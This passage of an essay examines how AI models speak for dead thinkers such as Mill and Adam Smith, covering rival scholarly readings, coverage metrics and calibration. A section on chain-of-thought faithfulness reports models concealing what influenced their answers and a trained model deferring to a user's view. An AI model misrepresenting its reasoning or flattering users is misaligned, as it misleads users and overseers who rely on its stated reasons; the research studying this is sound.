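That rationale is a bridge premise, already written out in a sentence, but the exhibit plays only the reply. The visitor hears the comparison with newspapers but isn't told that a model chose it and could have chosen differently. In a 1906 speech, Roosevelt compared journalists who reported nothing but scandal to the man with the muck-rake in *The Pilgrim's Progress*, who never looks up from the filth. A model that started from that speech could have produced a Roosevelt who distrusted social media, with sources just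 as good. Wang and colleagues say that their method lets Roosevelt discuss modern topics without inventing facts. That may well be true, but the model still invented his opinion of social media.

The Mill answer would have the same problem if a chatbot gave it in Mill's voice. "A post on a platform is like a newspaper article" would become "I regard a post much as I would a newspaper article", and the model's assumption would sound like Mill's belief.

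A third-person answer can also omit its labels, and "Mill would have opposed it" on its own is no more informative than "I would oppose it" in Mill's voice. But a third-person writer can add "assuming that a post is like a newspaper article" without breaking an impersonation.

Museums have a reason to resist such additions. *If These Walls Could Talk*, a 2026 paper on museum chatbots, describes one that spoke as a mannequin. Its designers told it to reply "I do not know anything about that" when the historical sources had no answer. Test users got that reply when they asked about his favorite dish or his pets. Visitors and staff liked the chatbot better the less the designers restricted it. People might also tire of a Roosevelt who kept labelling his own sentences.

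The label could come from the interface instead of the character. Talk to TR already displays captions, and one could read "Roosevelt never saw social media. Our software chose this comparison." The library's text chat, Campfire, which draws on the same collection but has no avatar, could print the rationale above each answer.

### Whether the stated steps produced the verdict

A third-person answer with accurate labels may still misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. As with citations, the model may have reached the verdict first and written the supporting sentences afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

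In the best-known early study, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the multiple-choice options. These changes influenced the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not reflect them (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

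Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and in 53.9% of those with the professor hint. The result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A method that began by searching for keywords gave 97.3% for the professor hint, because it counted reasoning that mentioned the professor without treating the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

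Users often see only the final answer, which is where inference labels would appear. In a rough keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked for a choice among four options, not an explanation, so the models might mention more if a user asked for labelled steps. Still, an influence that appears in the reasoning may not appear in the answer.

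Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps of the reasoning made a difference. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. The effect of a step is the change it makes in the chance of reaching the model's original answer:

effect = P(original answer | reasoning including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step)

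In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first statement had no effect, and the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other models did poorly at picking out the influential steps from the text alone, so a human reader of a labelled answer may not be able to either.

Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 stories in which someone had behaved badly, and asked for a moral judgment. At least one reasoning step clearly affected the judgment in 58% of its responses. When the prompt included a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong, this fell to 15%. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the model began writing out its reasoning. If larger models behave the same way, a user who reveals her own view of platforms could get six well-labelled sentences about Mill that had no influence on the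 verdict.

Researchers can at least test a bridge premise that is stated. *Position* (2026) describes a method of changing whatever the reasoning called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The Mill answer relies on the premise that people read posts by themselves and have time to think. A researcher could ask the same question about a platform where thousands of people watch a live feed together outside a minister's house. If the model still compared posts to newspaper articles and gave the same verdict, its stated reason probably didn't produce that verdict.

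Training can make stated reasoning more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave models questions with a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to state the cue's influence. Hase and Potts then trained the first model on the versions that led to correct predictions. On a set of logic problems, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

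The trained model could still defer to the user. In one example, a woman had eaten a donut her husband was saving, and the user thought this was no big deal. The model first argued that she was in the wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and sided with the user. In an answer about Mill, a sentence disclosing that kind of adjustment would be more useful than accurate citations.

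Training barely helped with cues that argued against an answer, and it added only about two points of accuracy when the second model had to predict answers to related questions instead of the same question without a cue. Even so, the best prompt that Hase and Potts tried on a large Qwen model scored 25 points lower than training on their main measure, so telling a model to label its steps will probably not make those steps faithful.

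Labels can still be useful, because a reader who thinks that posts are nothing like newspaper articles can reject the premise without knowing what happened inside the model, just as a lawyer can appeal against a judge's written reasons even if the judge made up his mind before writing them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes the earlier steps that a model's conclusion depends on from the steps that logically support it. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect on the model's chance of reaching its answer. The Mill verdict depends logically on its premise about newspapers, however the model reached that verdict.

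This defense works best when the premise is bad. A model that has settled on a verdict can usually find a reasonable premise to support it. A user who wants lies taken down might get an answer that compares platforms to Mill's mob, while one who fears censorship might get an answer that compares them to newspapers. Both answers could have accurate labels, and neither user would have much reason to dispute a premise she already believed.

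## Rival readings and real scholarly disputes

If an AI must give rival readings, a user who fears censorship should learn that Mill's words also fit a comparison between platforms and a mob. But a language model can invent a scholarly disagreement as easily as a quotation, so the requirement helps only if the disagreement is real.

A real rival reading has an identifiable defender who argues for it from the text, and specialists still take the argument seriously. Niesen's minority reading of Mill on false statements of fact qualifies because he argues from the 1825 article and anyone can check his reasoning. An AI that writes "Some scholars see Mill as an early supporter of content moderation" has not reported a real rival reading unless it also names the scholars and what they cite.

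### Adam Smith on laws that favor workers

People have argued for more than two centuries about what Adam Smith would have thought of a minimum wage. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that when the legislature regulates disputes between masters and workmen, "its counsellors are always the masters." He concluded that a regulation in favor of the workmen is "always just and equitable", while one in favor of the masters sometimes is not.

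Smith's example was a law that required masters in several trades to pay their workmen in money rather than goods. He thought this imposed no real hardship on the masters, because they only had to pay in money what they had pretended to pay in goods. The law stopped a kind of cheating without regulating the amount of the wage. Quoted without this example, the remark seems to approve every minimum wage law.

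Smith's remarks on wage rates, just before this passage, offer less support for a minimum wage. He noted that the old practice of setting wages by law had died out, and he quoted a Doctor Burn, who thought it was time to give up the attempt because equal wages leave no room for industry or ingenuity. He also objected to a law still in force that barred London's master tailors from paying more than about two shillings and sevenpence a day, but that law set a maximum wage. These remarks don't settle what he thought of a minimum. Magistrates had set wages for centuries, so he could have answered the question, and a claim about his answer is therefore a near extrapolation.

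Politicians were making such claims within six years of Smith's death. During the grain shortage of 1795–96, Samuel Whitbread proposed a minimum wage for farm workers, and the prime minister, William Pitt, opposed it. According to Depew, both men cited Smith, Whitbread to support regulating wages and Pitt to support laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone.

Scholars still disagree about who had the better claim. Aspromourgos (2023), in *Smith at 300*, starts from the passage on payment in goods and asks why Smith would let the state interfere with a contract both sides had accepted. Smith's stated reason concerns only who advises the legislature. Aspromourgos finds a deeper reason two chapters earlier, where Smith says it is easy to foresee which side will impose its terms in an ordinary wage dispute. On this reading, Smith wanted the law to limit the masters' bargaining power,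 and he opened the door "at least a little way" to regulating unequal economic power today.

In *Moral Sentiments and the Minimum Wage* (2010), David Plowman and Chris Perryer contrast Adam Smith's concern for a just society with his account of self-interest. They acknowledge that the two can point to different policies, but conclude that he would probably have supported minimum wages.

On the market-friendly side, Martin (2011), in *Adam Smith and Liberal Economics*, disputes a 1992 essay by the historian Emma Rothschild. He takes the essay to imply that Whitbread's minimum wage was consistent with Smith's outlook, and that Pitt's opposition to it showed a coldness toward the poor foreign to Smith. Martin replies that this conflict between compassion and economic principle appears neither in Smith's writings nor in what Whitbread and Pitt said in Parliament. A popular version of the market-friendly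 reading, AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Labor Markets*, relies on Smith's theory that prices continually move toward a natural level, and treats a minimum wage as a distortion of the natural price of work.

The best-known version came from the Chicago economists Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Gary Becker. Kaufman (2016), in *Adam Smith's Economics and the Modern Minimum Wage Debate*, argues that they relied on a one-sided reading of Smith's book when they claimed his authority for opposing minimum wages.

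"Egalitarian" and "market-friendly" are also less opposed than they sound. Discussing Rothschild's later book *Economic Sentiments*, Darwall describes a deeply egalitarian Smith who attacked regulations and compulsory apprenticeships as much for equal dignity as for efficiency. In the same chapter as the payment-in-goods passage, Smith calls a poor man's strength and skill his most sacred property and says nobody should stop him from using them as he thinks proper. A reader can take that as a defense of free markets or of the poor, and Smith probably meant both.

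The texts best support Aspromourgos's modest claim. Smith approved of a law that protected workers from their employers, so he can't have opposed all such laws. The word "therefore" in his argument makes it harder to extend that approval to a minimum wage. He thought a law favoring workmen must be fair because it had passed even though the legislature listened only to masters. Applying this to a modern minimum wage assumes that legislatures still take their advice from employers, but many now hear from unions and from workers who vote.

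Public debate usually skips that step. The economist Jacob Viner joked that only someone with very peculiar theories could fail to find support for them in *The Wealth of Nations*. In a 2013 speech, Barack Obama called for a higher minimum wage and quoted Smith's view that people who feed, clothe and lodge everyone else should be tolerably well fed, clothed and lodged themselves. Conversable Economist's *Barack Obama, Adam Smith and the Minimum Wage* (2013) puts the quotation in context. Smith was asking whether better conditions for the poor are good for society. He said they were, but he did not propose to secure them by law.

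The journalist Jonathan Schlefer had less evidence when he claimed that Smith believed each society sets a living wage. He cited a phrase about things that, by custom, even the poorest respectable people cannot decently go without. Cafe Hayek's *Adam Smith Was No Proto-"Progressive"* (2014) pointed out that the phrase comes from a chapter on taxation. Smith was defining "necessaries" in order to discuss taxes on them.

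### Invented, outdated and fringe readings

A model may invent a reading that no scholar defends, either to fill a list or by splitting one scholar's argument in two and giving each half the name of a school. An invented reading is harder to catch than an invented quotation, because searching for its exact words can't show whether anyone holds the view. The reader has to look for someone who does, and if she finds no one, she may only have searched badly.

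A reading is outdated if it once had good defenders but later evidence has overturned it. Some nineteenth-century German scholars thought that Adam Smith's first book, on sympathy, contradicted *The Wealth of Nations*, and they attributed the change to his meeting French economists during a visit to France in 1764–66. In 1896 Edwin Cannan published a student's notes of Smith's Glasgow lectures, which showed that Smith had been teaching much of his economics before that visit. An answer can mention the older explanation as history, but presenting it as a current option would mislead the reader.

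Fringe readings are easy to mistake for real rivals because they have living or recent defenders. The economist Murray Rothbard called Adam Smith a shameless plagiarist in 1995, and few Smith scholars agree. An answer about Smith's originality could include Rothbard's view if it also made clear how isolated that view is. Writing "scholars are divided" and giving Rothbard half the space would be an error.

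A reading is fringe if specialists who reject it see no need to answer it. Niesen's is a minority reading, but it isn't fringe. A reading also doesn't have to come from a professor to be taken seriously. The blog Cafe Hayek makes a correct point about the chapter on taxation, which anyone with a copy of Smith can confirm.

### Measuring coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October survey of research on how models handle human disagreement, define two measures that work for scholarly readings too. Both compare an answer with a reference list of views that people really support:

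coverage = listed views that the answer includes / all views on the list

validity = listed views that the answer includes / all views in the answer

Suppose the reference list has four readings of what Smith's work implies about a minimum wage.

| Reading | Defender | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| His case for free markets rules it out | Friedman, Stigler and Becker, as Kaufman describes them | His theory of natural prices |
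| He cared about the poor but gave no support to a wage law | Martin | His writings and the debate of 1795–96 |
| The law may limit employers' bargaining power | Aspromourgos | The passage on payment in goods and the chapter on wages |
| *The Wealth of Nations* is ambiguous | Rothschild | Both Whitbread and Pitt could fairly draw on it |

An AI answer gives five readings. Three are on the list: the Chicago reading, Aspromourgos's and Rothschild's. The model made up the other two, which are that Smith wanted to tie wages to the price of bread, and that he came round to a legal minimum in his last years. Then

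coverage = 3/4 = 75%

validity = 3/5 = 60%.

An answer should be scored on both validity and coverage. If it gave only Aspromourgos's reading, its validity would be perfect, but it would cover only 25% of the list. Giving twenty readings, including all four on the list, would bring coverage to 100% but reduce validity to 20%, and a user could not tell which four were on the list.

Repetition can also distort the scores. If the answer restated the Chicago reading in different words, a careless scorer would count four good readings out of six and raise the answer's validity to 67%. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, prevent this by matching each view in an answer with at most one view on the list. Before they removed near-duplicates from their lists, only 48% of the samples in their data were free of redundant views.

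The scores also depend on how finely the list divides the readings. A historian might say that the Chicago economists and Martin disagree about Smith's feelings but not about the minimum wage, and merge their entries. The list would then have three readings, and the same answer would have 100% coverage.

### Who decides which readings belong on the list

Many researchers who study political opinion count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large share of the population would agree with it. Popularity is a sensible test for opinions about gun control but a bad one for readings of Smith. Millions of people who have never opened *The Wealth of Nations* believe that he opposed all government interference, but the passage on payment in goods shows that he didn't.

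Scholars would therefore have to build the list. They could begin by searching handbooks, review essays and specialist journals for authors who name the people they disagree with. Each entry should summarize the reading in one sentence and give its defender, date, main passages and strongest objection. Martin and Aspromourgos could then each check that the entry for his own reading matches what he meant. This would apply a version of Skinner's test to living interpreters, who can answer for themselves.

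The hard decisions are about which readings to leave out. Economists who admire free markets and labor historians would probably list different readings of Smith, so a panel should include both, publish its rule for inclusion and record the readings it rejected. Dissenting members could mark an entry as disputed. The list also needs a date, because a newly found letter could make a current reading outdated. A panel that reads only English will miss part of the literature, since scholars in Japan and Germany have long studied Smith.

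Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about opinion research. What a coverage score measures depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how they settled their disagreements. They also warn against relying on a model for scoring until someone has compared its judgments with people's, particularly for views the model may have little information about. A model with no information about Martin's article might mark his reading as invented.

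### How well models report disagreement

The closest evidence on coverage concerns present-day opinions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test called OvertonBench, named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. They gave each of 1,208 Americans three questions from a set of 60 on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight AI models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

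On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the views that the researchers found. All eight models together covered only 69%. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views on the 15 political questions that OvertonBench shares with an earlier study of political slant. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and rests on only seven models. A plausible explanation is that a model can seem neutral by giving one bland answer from the middle. For example, "Smith valued both free markets and fairness to workers" would offend nobody, but the reader wouldn't learn what Martin and Rothschild disagree on.

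OvertonBench does not measure validity, so it does not penalize an answer for adding views that nobody holds. Fu and his coauthors' training method has the same gap. It rewards a model for covering the listed views and for making its own views distinct from one another, but it does not penalize an invented view that is distinct. Their results do suggest that asking for several perspectives helps. On a 100-point measure of how well answers matched the listed views, a small Qwen model scored 16.6 without an explicit request, 27.2 with one and 46.7 after training. Requiring rival readings might therefore improve coverage somewhat, though the tests used everyday moral situations, not scholarly disputes.

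Models may be especially likely to leave out unusual readings. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared writing by people and by five small open models. In Harry Potter fan fiction, about 97% of the models' passages resembled something a person had written, but they came close to only 47% of the human passages. A separate human sample of the same size came close to 89%. The models fell furthest behind on the least typical passages. Making their word choices more random brought them close to more of the human passages, but more of their output then fell outside the human range. If the same pattern holds for scholarship, an answer about Mill would usually include the standard reading and miss Niesen's, and pushing the model for less typical answers could produce readings that no scholar has proposed.

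#### When one side is false

Asking for rival readings can do harm where there is no real dispute. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 politically contested events from 45 countries. The researchers paired each event with a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or movement had promoted. They asked five medium-sized models about the events in eleven formats, including textbook chapters and museum labels, and three other models judged which account each answer was closer to.

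When the questions asked for accurate information, between 11% and 32% of answers, depending on the model, were not close enough to the factual account. Many of these answers softened or left out the worst facts, but others showed false balance by treating both accounts as equally valid. False balance made up 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's failures, though that model had the fewest failures overall.

One format asked for a paragraph supporting a disputed claim and a paragraph opposing it, which is close to asking for rival readings. This format was among those with the most revisionist answers, partly because the judges counted an answer as false balance if it gave both sides as requested without saying which was right. But a reader who gets two equal paragraphs about whether a massacre happened has reason to complain. Models also gave the revisionist account in more than 80% of cases when users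 asked for it outright.

Ortu and colleagues compiled the accounts without professional historians and present the scores as a starting point for expert review. The events in those accounts also have a documented factual core, whereas the dispute over Smith is about what his words imply. Still, a model can present a settled question as open or an open one as settled, so it has to check whether a dispute is real before choosing how many sides to give.

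#### When models agree

A developer might try to find real readings by asking several models and keeping what they agree on. *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation* (Celli and Spathoulas, 2025) provides some evidence on how much models agree. Three models and three students read short descriptions of 106 decades, from early Rome to modern Mexico, and assigned each decade to a phase of a historical cycle. With five phases, the models agreed more with one another than the students did, at 0.330 against 0.091 on a scale where 0 is chance level. With three phases and three different students, the people agreed slightly more, at 0.253 against 0.228. The common summary that models agree more than people about history therefore holds for only one of the two comparisons, and agreement was low in every case.

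High agreement would not have shown that the models were correct, because they learned from much of the same text. If three models repeat one popular account of Smith, that is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The same problem affects simulated philosophers, who may agree with one another more than the real ones do.

The study's treatment of China in the 1960s also shows how much depends on who writes the reference answer. The description of the decade mentioned the Cultural Revolution, political violence and millions of people purged or persecuted. All the students and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled it a crisis or a decline, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 labelled it growth or rise. Celli and Spathoulas treat growth as the right answer and crisis as a Eurocentric bias, because the theory behind the labels, like some Chinese historians, emphasizes the new culture that brought people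 together. Many historians would reject that reading, and with a different reference answer, the students would have been right and Claude and GPT-4 biased.

None of these studies tested models on an actual dispute in the history of philosophy. The students in Celli and Spathoulas's study had no expertise in history and were labelling decades, not interpreting a text. The four studies of coverage that met the criteria for Wu and Bodhwani's survey all used the views of a general population, not those of a smaller group such as Smith scholars.

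Researchers could run a simple, direct test by having specialists list the readings in ten disputes like the one over Smith, then asking models to supply the readings without seeing the lists. Letting the models choose from a list would make the test too easy. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical knowledge and found that performance collapsed when open-ended questions replaced multiple-choice ones. Specialists would also have to check any reading that was not on their list before calling it invented, since it may come from an article they missed.

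### Choosing the reading one likes

Giving a user four real readings of Smith may let her choose the one she already prefers. A supporter of minimum wages can cite Plowman and Perryer's conclusion, an opponent can cite the Chicago reading, and both can say that scholars agree with them. This could be worse than a single biased answer, which the user might have doubted.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic count this kind of choice as an advantage. They write that a range of perspectives lets users and policymakers select those closest to their own values. That makes sense when the question is whether to raise the minimum wage, because a reader's values should affect the answer, but those values have no bearing on what Smith thought.

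The best reply is to have the answer rank the readings and give reasons. It could put Aspromourgos's modest claim first, because that claim needs little beyond a law that Smith approved and his remarks on bargaining power. The claims that Smith would have supported a minimum wage and that he would have opposed one might tie for second. The case for support depends on treating a wage floor as similar to a rule that masters must actually pay what they claimed to pay. The case for opposition can draw on Burn's objection to equal wages, but a minimum wage doesn't make wages equal, since employers can still pay good workers more. A user who favors minimum wages can still choose the reading she likes, but she can see what she has to assume to hold it.

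The ranking should depend on evidence, not on how many scholars hold each view. OvertonBench has a second score that gives more weight to more common opinions, which is reasonable for a survey of the public. Applied to Mill, that score would put Niesen's reading near the bottom because few scholars hold it, however strong the evidence from the 1825 article.

Ranking the readings only reduces the problem, because a ranking is also an interpretation. A model biased toward its user's views could put her favorite reading first and give good reasons for it, providing a scholarly argument for what she already believed. Developers can make this harder by having the specialists who compile the reference list also rank the readings, before any user asks a question. The model would then copy the ranking and its reasons, as it copies quotations from a fixed edition, so users with opposite politics would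 see the same order.

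## Stated uncertainty and the tests that could ground it

The fourth requirement is that an answer state how likely its top-ranked reading of Adam Smith is to be right, since a ranking alone does not show this. A model can easily meet the requirement with a phrase such as "Smith might have supported a minimum wage", which cannot be wrong whatever Smith thought. A hedge is useful if it specifies what is uncertain and how uncertain it is, and if someone has compared the model's past estimates with results.

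### Four sources of doubt

The record may have gaps. Shortly before he died in 1790, Smith had friends burn sixteen volumes of his manuscripts. He had worked for years on a book about law and government, where a view on wage laws would have belonged, and scholars know that project mainly from students' notes on his lectures. One set of those notes turned up as late as 1958, so new finds can still reduce this kind of doubt.

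Scholars may disagree about what the surviving record means. Martin and Aspromourgos use the same edition of *The Wealth of Nations* but disagree about what it implies. Another manuscript might help resolve the dispute, but a better argument might help just as much.

Applying a thinker's view to a new case adds another source of uncertainty, because it requires a bridge premise linking the case to what the thinker wrote. A reader can be certain what Mill wrote about corn-dealers and what he meant, and still doubt that a neighborhood group on social media counts as a mob.

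Finally, the question may have no determinate answer. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine compared the claim that Julius Caesar, commanding in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb with the claim that he would have used catapults. Either can sound reasonable, depending on whether the speaker imagines a Caesar who knows about modern weapons, and no discovery about the real Caesar would settle which is right. "Mill would have opposed a law on platforms" may be a claim of this kind, since it depends heavily on what we imagine Mill knows about platforms. Giving it a probability of 50% would be misleading, because that suggests a definite answer exists and we just don't know it. The AI's answer should say which assumptions the verdict depends on.

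A single confidence figure doesn't show why an answer is uncertain. Two answers might both report 60% confidence, one because half of the thinker's letters are lost and the other because the premise connecting the thinker's views to social media is weak. The user can't do anything about the lost letters, but she may know enough about social media to adjust the second figure herself.

### What a score needs

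Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a price on each forecast:

cost = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for a set of forecasts is their average penalty, so lower scores are better.

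In April 1868, as a member of Parliament, Mill spoke in favor of keeping the death penalty for the worst murders, partly because he thought it less cruel than a lifetime of hard labor. Suppose a model trained only on his earlier work predicts that he wanted to abolish hanging for murder, a natural guess about a liberal reformer. If the model assigned this false claim a probability of 80%, the squared-error penalty would be 0.8², or 0.64. At 50%, it would be 0.25.

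| Stated confidence | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The formula rewards a forecaster for stating her real confidence. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 60% of the time. A model that states 60% for each of them will pay, on average,

(0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

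If it exaggerates and states 80%, it will pay

(0.6 × 0.2²) + (0.4 × 0.8²) = 0.024 + 0.256 = 0.28.

Retreating to 50% costs 0.25, which is also worse than 0.24. No other figure does better than 60%.

Good calibration alone does not make stated confidence useful. Suppose half of a set of claims about Mill are true. A model that gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the user distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Its mean squared error (Brier score) is 0.25. A model that judges each claim true or false with 90% confidence, and is right nine times in ten, is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.09, where lower is better.

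Verbal hedges can't be scored until someone turns them into numbers, and people assign very different numbers to the same hedge. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

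The scoring formula can't be applied to a new question about a dead thinker's views, because there is no outcome to enter. Mill made a speech about hanging but none about platforms, so nobody can enter a 1 or a 0 for a prediction of his view on platforms. A panel of Mill scholars could vote on what he would have said, but the score would then measure how well the model predicts the panel's vote. Averaging over many such questions doesn't help, because every outcome is missing.

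### Predicting what a thinker did say

A held-out test is a partial substitute. Researchers ask a model to predict something the thinker said that was not in the model's training data, then compare the prediction with the record. Mill's speech on hanging would be an excellent test question for a model whose training texts stop before April 1868, but current models have been trained on text about it. Even TimeCapsule, which was trained on British texts from 1800 to 1875, has too late a cutoff, and its sources include parliamentary records. The thinkers users most want to consult are the hardest to test this way because so much of their writing is online. Undigitized letters would be better material.

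Held-out questions also tend to come from the thinker's own time, so they test near extrapolation. Even then, a well-supported prediction can fail when the situation changes. Einstein spent years urging people to refuse military service, but in the summer of 1933, after Hitler had come to power, he wrote that if he were a Belgian he would not refuse it. A model given everything he published up to 1932 would probably have predicted the opposite with great confidence. Far extrapolation always involves a changed situation, and the change is usually larger than any the thinker had to respond to.

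#### The Dennett experiment

AI answers attributed to living thinkers are easier to test, since the thinkers can answer new questions themselves. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an experiment with Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind, who died in 2024. The researchers further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking out the best. They then showed people all five answers to each question and asked which one was Dennett's.

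The model imitated Dennett well enough that the 25 experts on his work chose his real answer only 51% of the time. Blind guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.

One question was whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, and joked that having a baby was still the best way to make one that does. Only five experts picked this answer. The most popular answer, picked by eleven, was a machine-generated claim that some robots already have beliefs, contrary to Dennett's view.

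Passing for a thinker is therefore different from predicting him. The experts were choosing the answer that looked most like Dennett's, and tone, favorite examples and sense of humor all contribute to that. A prediction is correct only if it matches the position he takes. If the model had put 80% on Dennett saying that some robots already have beliefs, its penalty would have been 0.64 however many experts it fooled. The researchers said that the model did not reliably represent his views. Current models are far ahead of GPT-3 and would probably imitate him better, but better imitation alone would not show that the predictions had improved.

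#### Right on average and wrong about the person

A model can predict most of a person's answers while capturing little that is specific to that person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models people's answers to earlier survey questions and had them predict the same people's responses to 17 further tasks. Accuracy averaged between 68% and 72%, depending on the model. But the correlation between the model's predictions and the person's actual answers was mostly below 0.30 on individual items, and on about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline.

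Both results are possible because people often give the same answers. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is 70% accurate but can't identify who says no. The twins also gave more sensible answers than the people they were modeled on. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, the twins produced by five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

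These figures come from ordinary people answering psychologists' questions, so they don't carry over to Mill, but the same statistical problem applies. A simulated Mill that answered every question like an average Victorian reformer would be right quite often. A good test would compare the simulation with that average reformer and concentrate on questions where Mill differed from his allies, such as capital punishment.

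Zhang and Ma also found that the relevance of the information mattered more than its amount. Models predicted answers to a personality test nearly as well from a selection of closely related earlier answers as from all the researchers' data, but did much worse from age, sex and similar facts. So a model given all 33 volumes of Mill's collected works may do no better than one given a single relevant speech.

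### Simulated philosophers with tidier views

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had an AI impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had taken a survey on whether science describes the world as it really is. The survey had 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist". On average, the impersonations' answers came within a few percent of the humans' answers, but their views were significantly more coherent and leaned slightly less toward scientific realism.

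Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, looked more closely at how views go together. They collected profiles of 277 professional philosophers, with whatever answers each had given to 100 questions from a large survey of the profession. They asked seven models to answer as each philosopher. The prompt listed the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and the model chose from options ranging from accepting a view to rejecting it.

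The real philosophers disagreed more than the models' answers suggested. The variance of their answers to a question, a measure of spread, was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' answers. The models also exaggerated how much a philosopher's specialism reveals about her opinions. GPT-5.1 almost always portrayed philosophers of biology as accepting the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. The correlation between that specialism and that view was 0.93. The strongest correlation between any specialism and any view was 0.57 among the 277 real philosophers and 0.29 in the full survey of 1,785. The 0.57 is the fairer comparison because extreme correlations are more likely in small samples.

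Some of the stereotypes were accurate. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, about 61 percentage points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this link. The models exaggerated other real differences. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the average gap in the models was 69 points.

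The design explains part of this. The models received career details but no names or writings, and they had to pick an answer. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, the best single guess for each is "accept", and the results leave out the other 40%. Even a perfect guesser would produce too little disagreement under those rules. But it would not have produced the 0.93, because the full survey found no significant link between the philosophy of biology and the biological view. The human data are also sparse. About 81% of the possible answers from the 277 philosophers are missing, since people skip questions outside their field, and some specialisms had fewer than five members.

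Training on real answers only partly fixed the problem. Shi and Haupt trained one small model on philosophers' responses to an earlier survey. The overall strength of the links between its answers became more realistic, but it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 of the 100 questions.

A simulated thinker with a tidy set of views will usually be too confident. If a model links defending free speech with opposing hanging, it will put a 90% probability on Mill opposing hanging, even though real philosophers' views fit together less neatly and justify a much lower number. Asking for probabilities instead of a single verdict should help somewhat, because an answer of 60% also gives a 40% chance that the guess is wrong.

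### What Chronologic measures

Chronologic, published by Underwood and colleagues in September 2026, is the most thorough test so far of how well models represent the past. One of its 866 questions asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The model has to answer in the manner of a 1922 book by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian. Basu wrote that Indians had been the first to introduce Western education, and pointed out that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's memorandum. An 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay serves as a decoy.

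For questions like this, another AI model compares the answer with the authentic one and with each decoy, and software turns the wins and losses into a score. The best models win most of these comparisons. GPT-5.6 scores highest on the writing tasks, with 71.7 compared to 90 for authentic answers.

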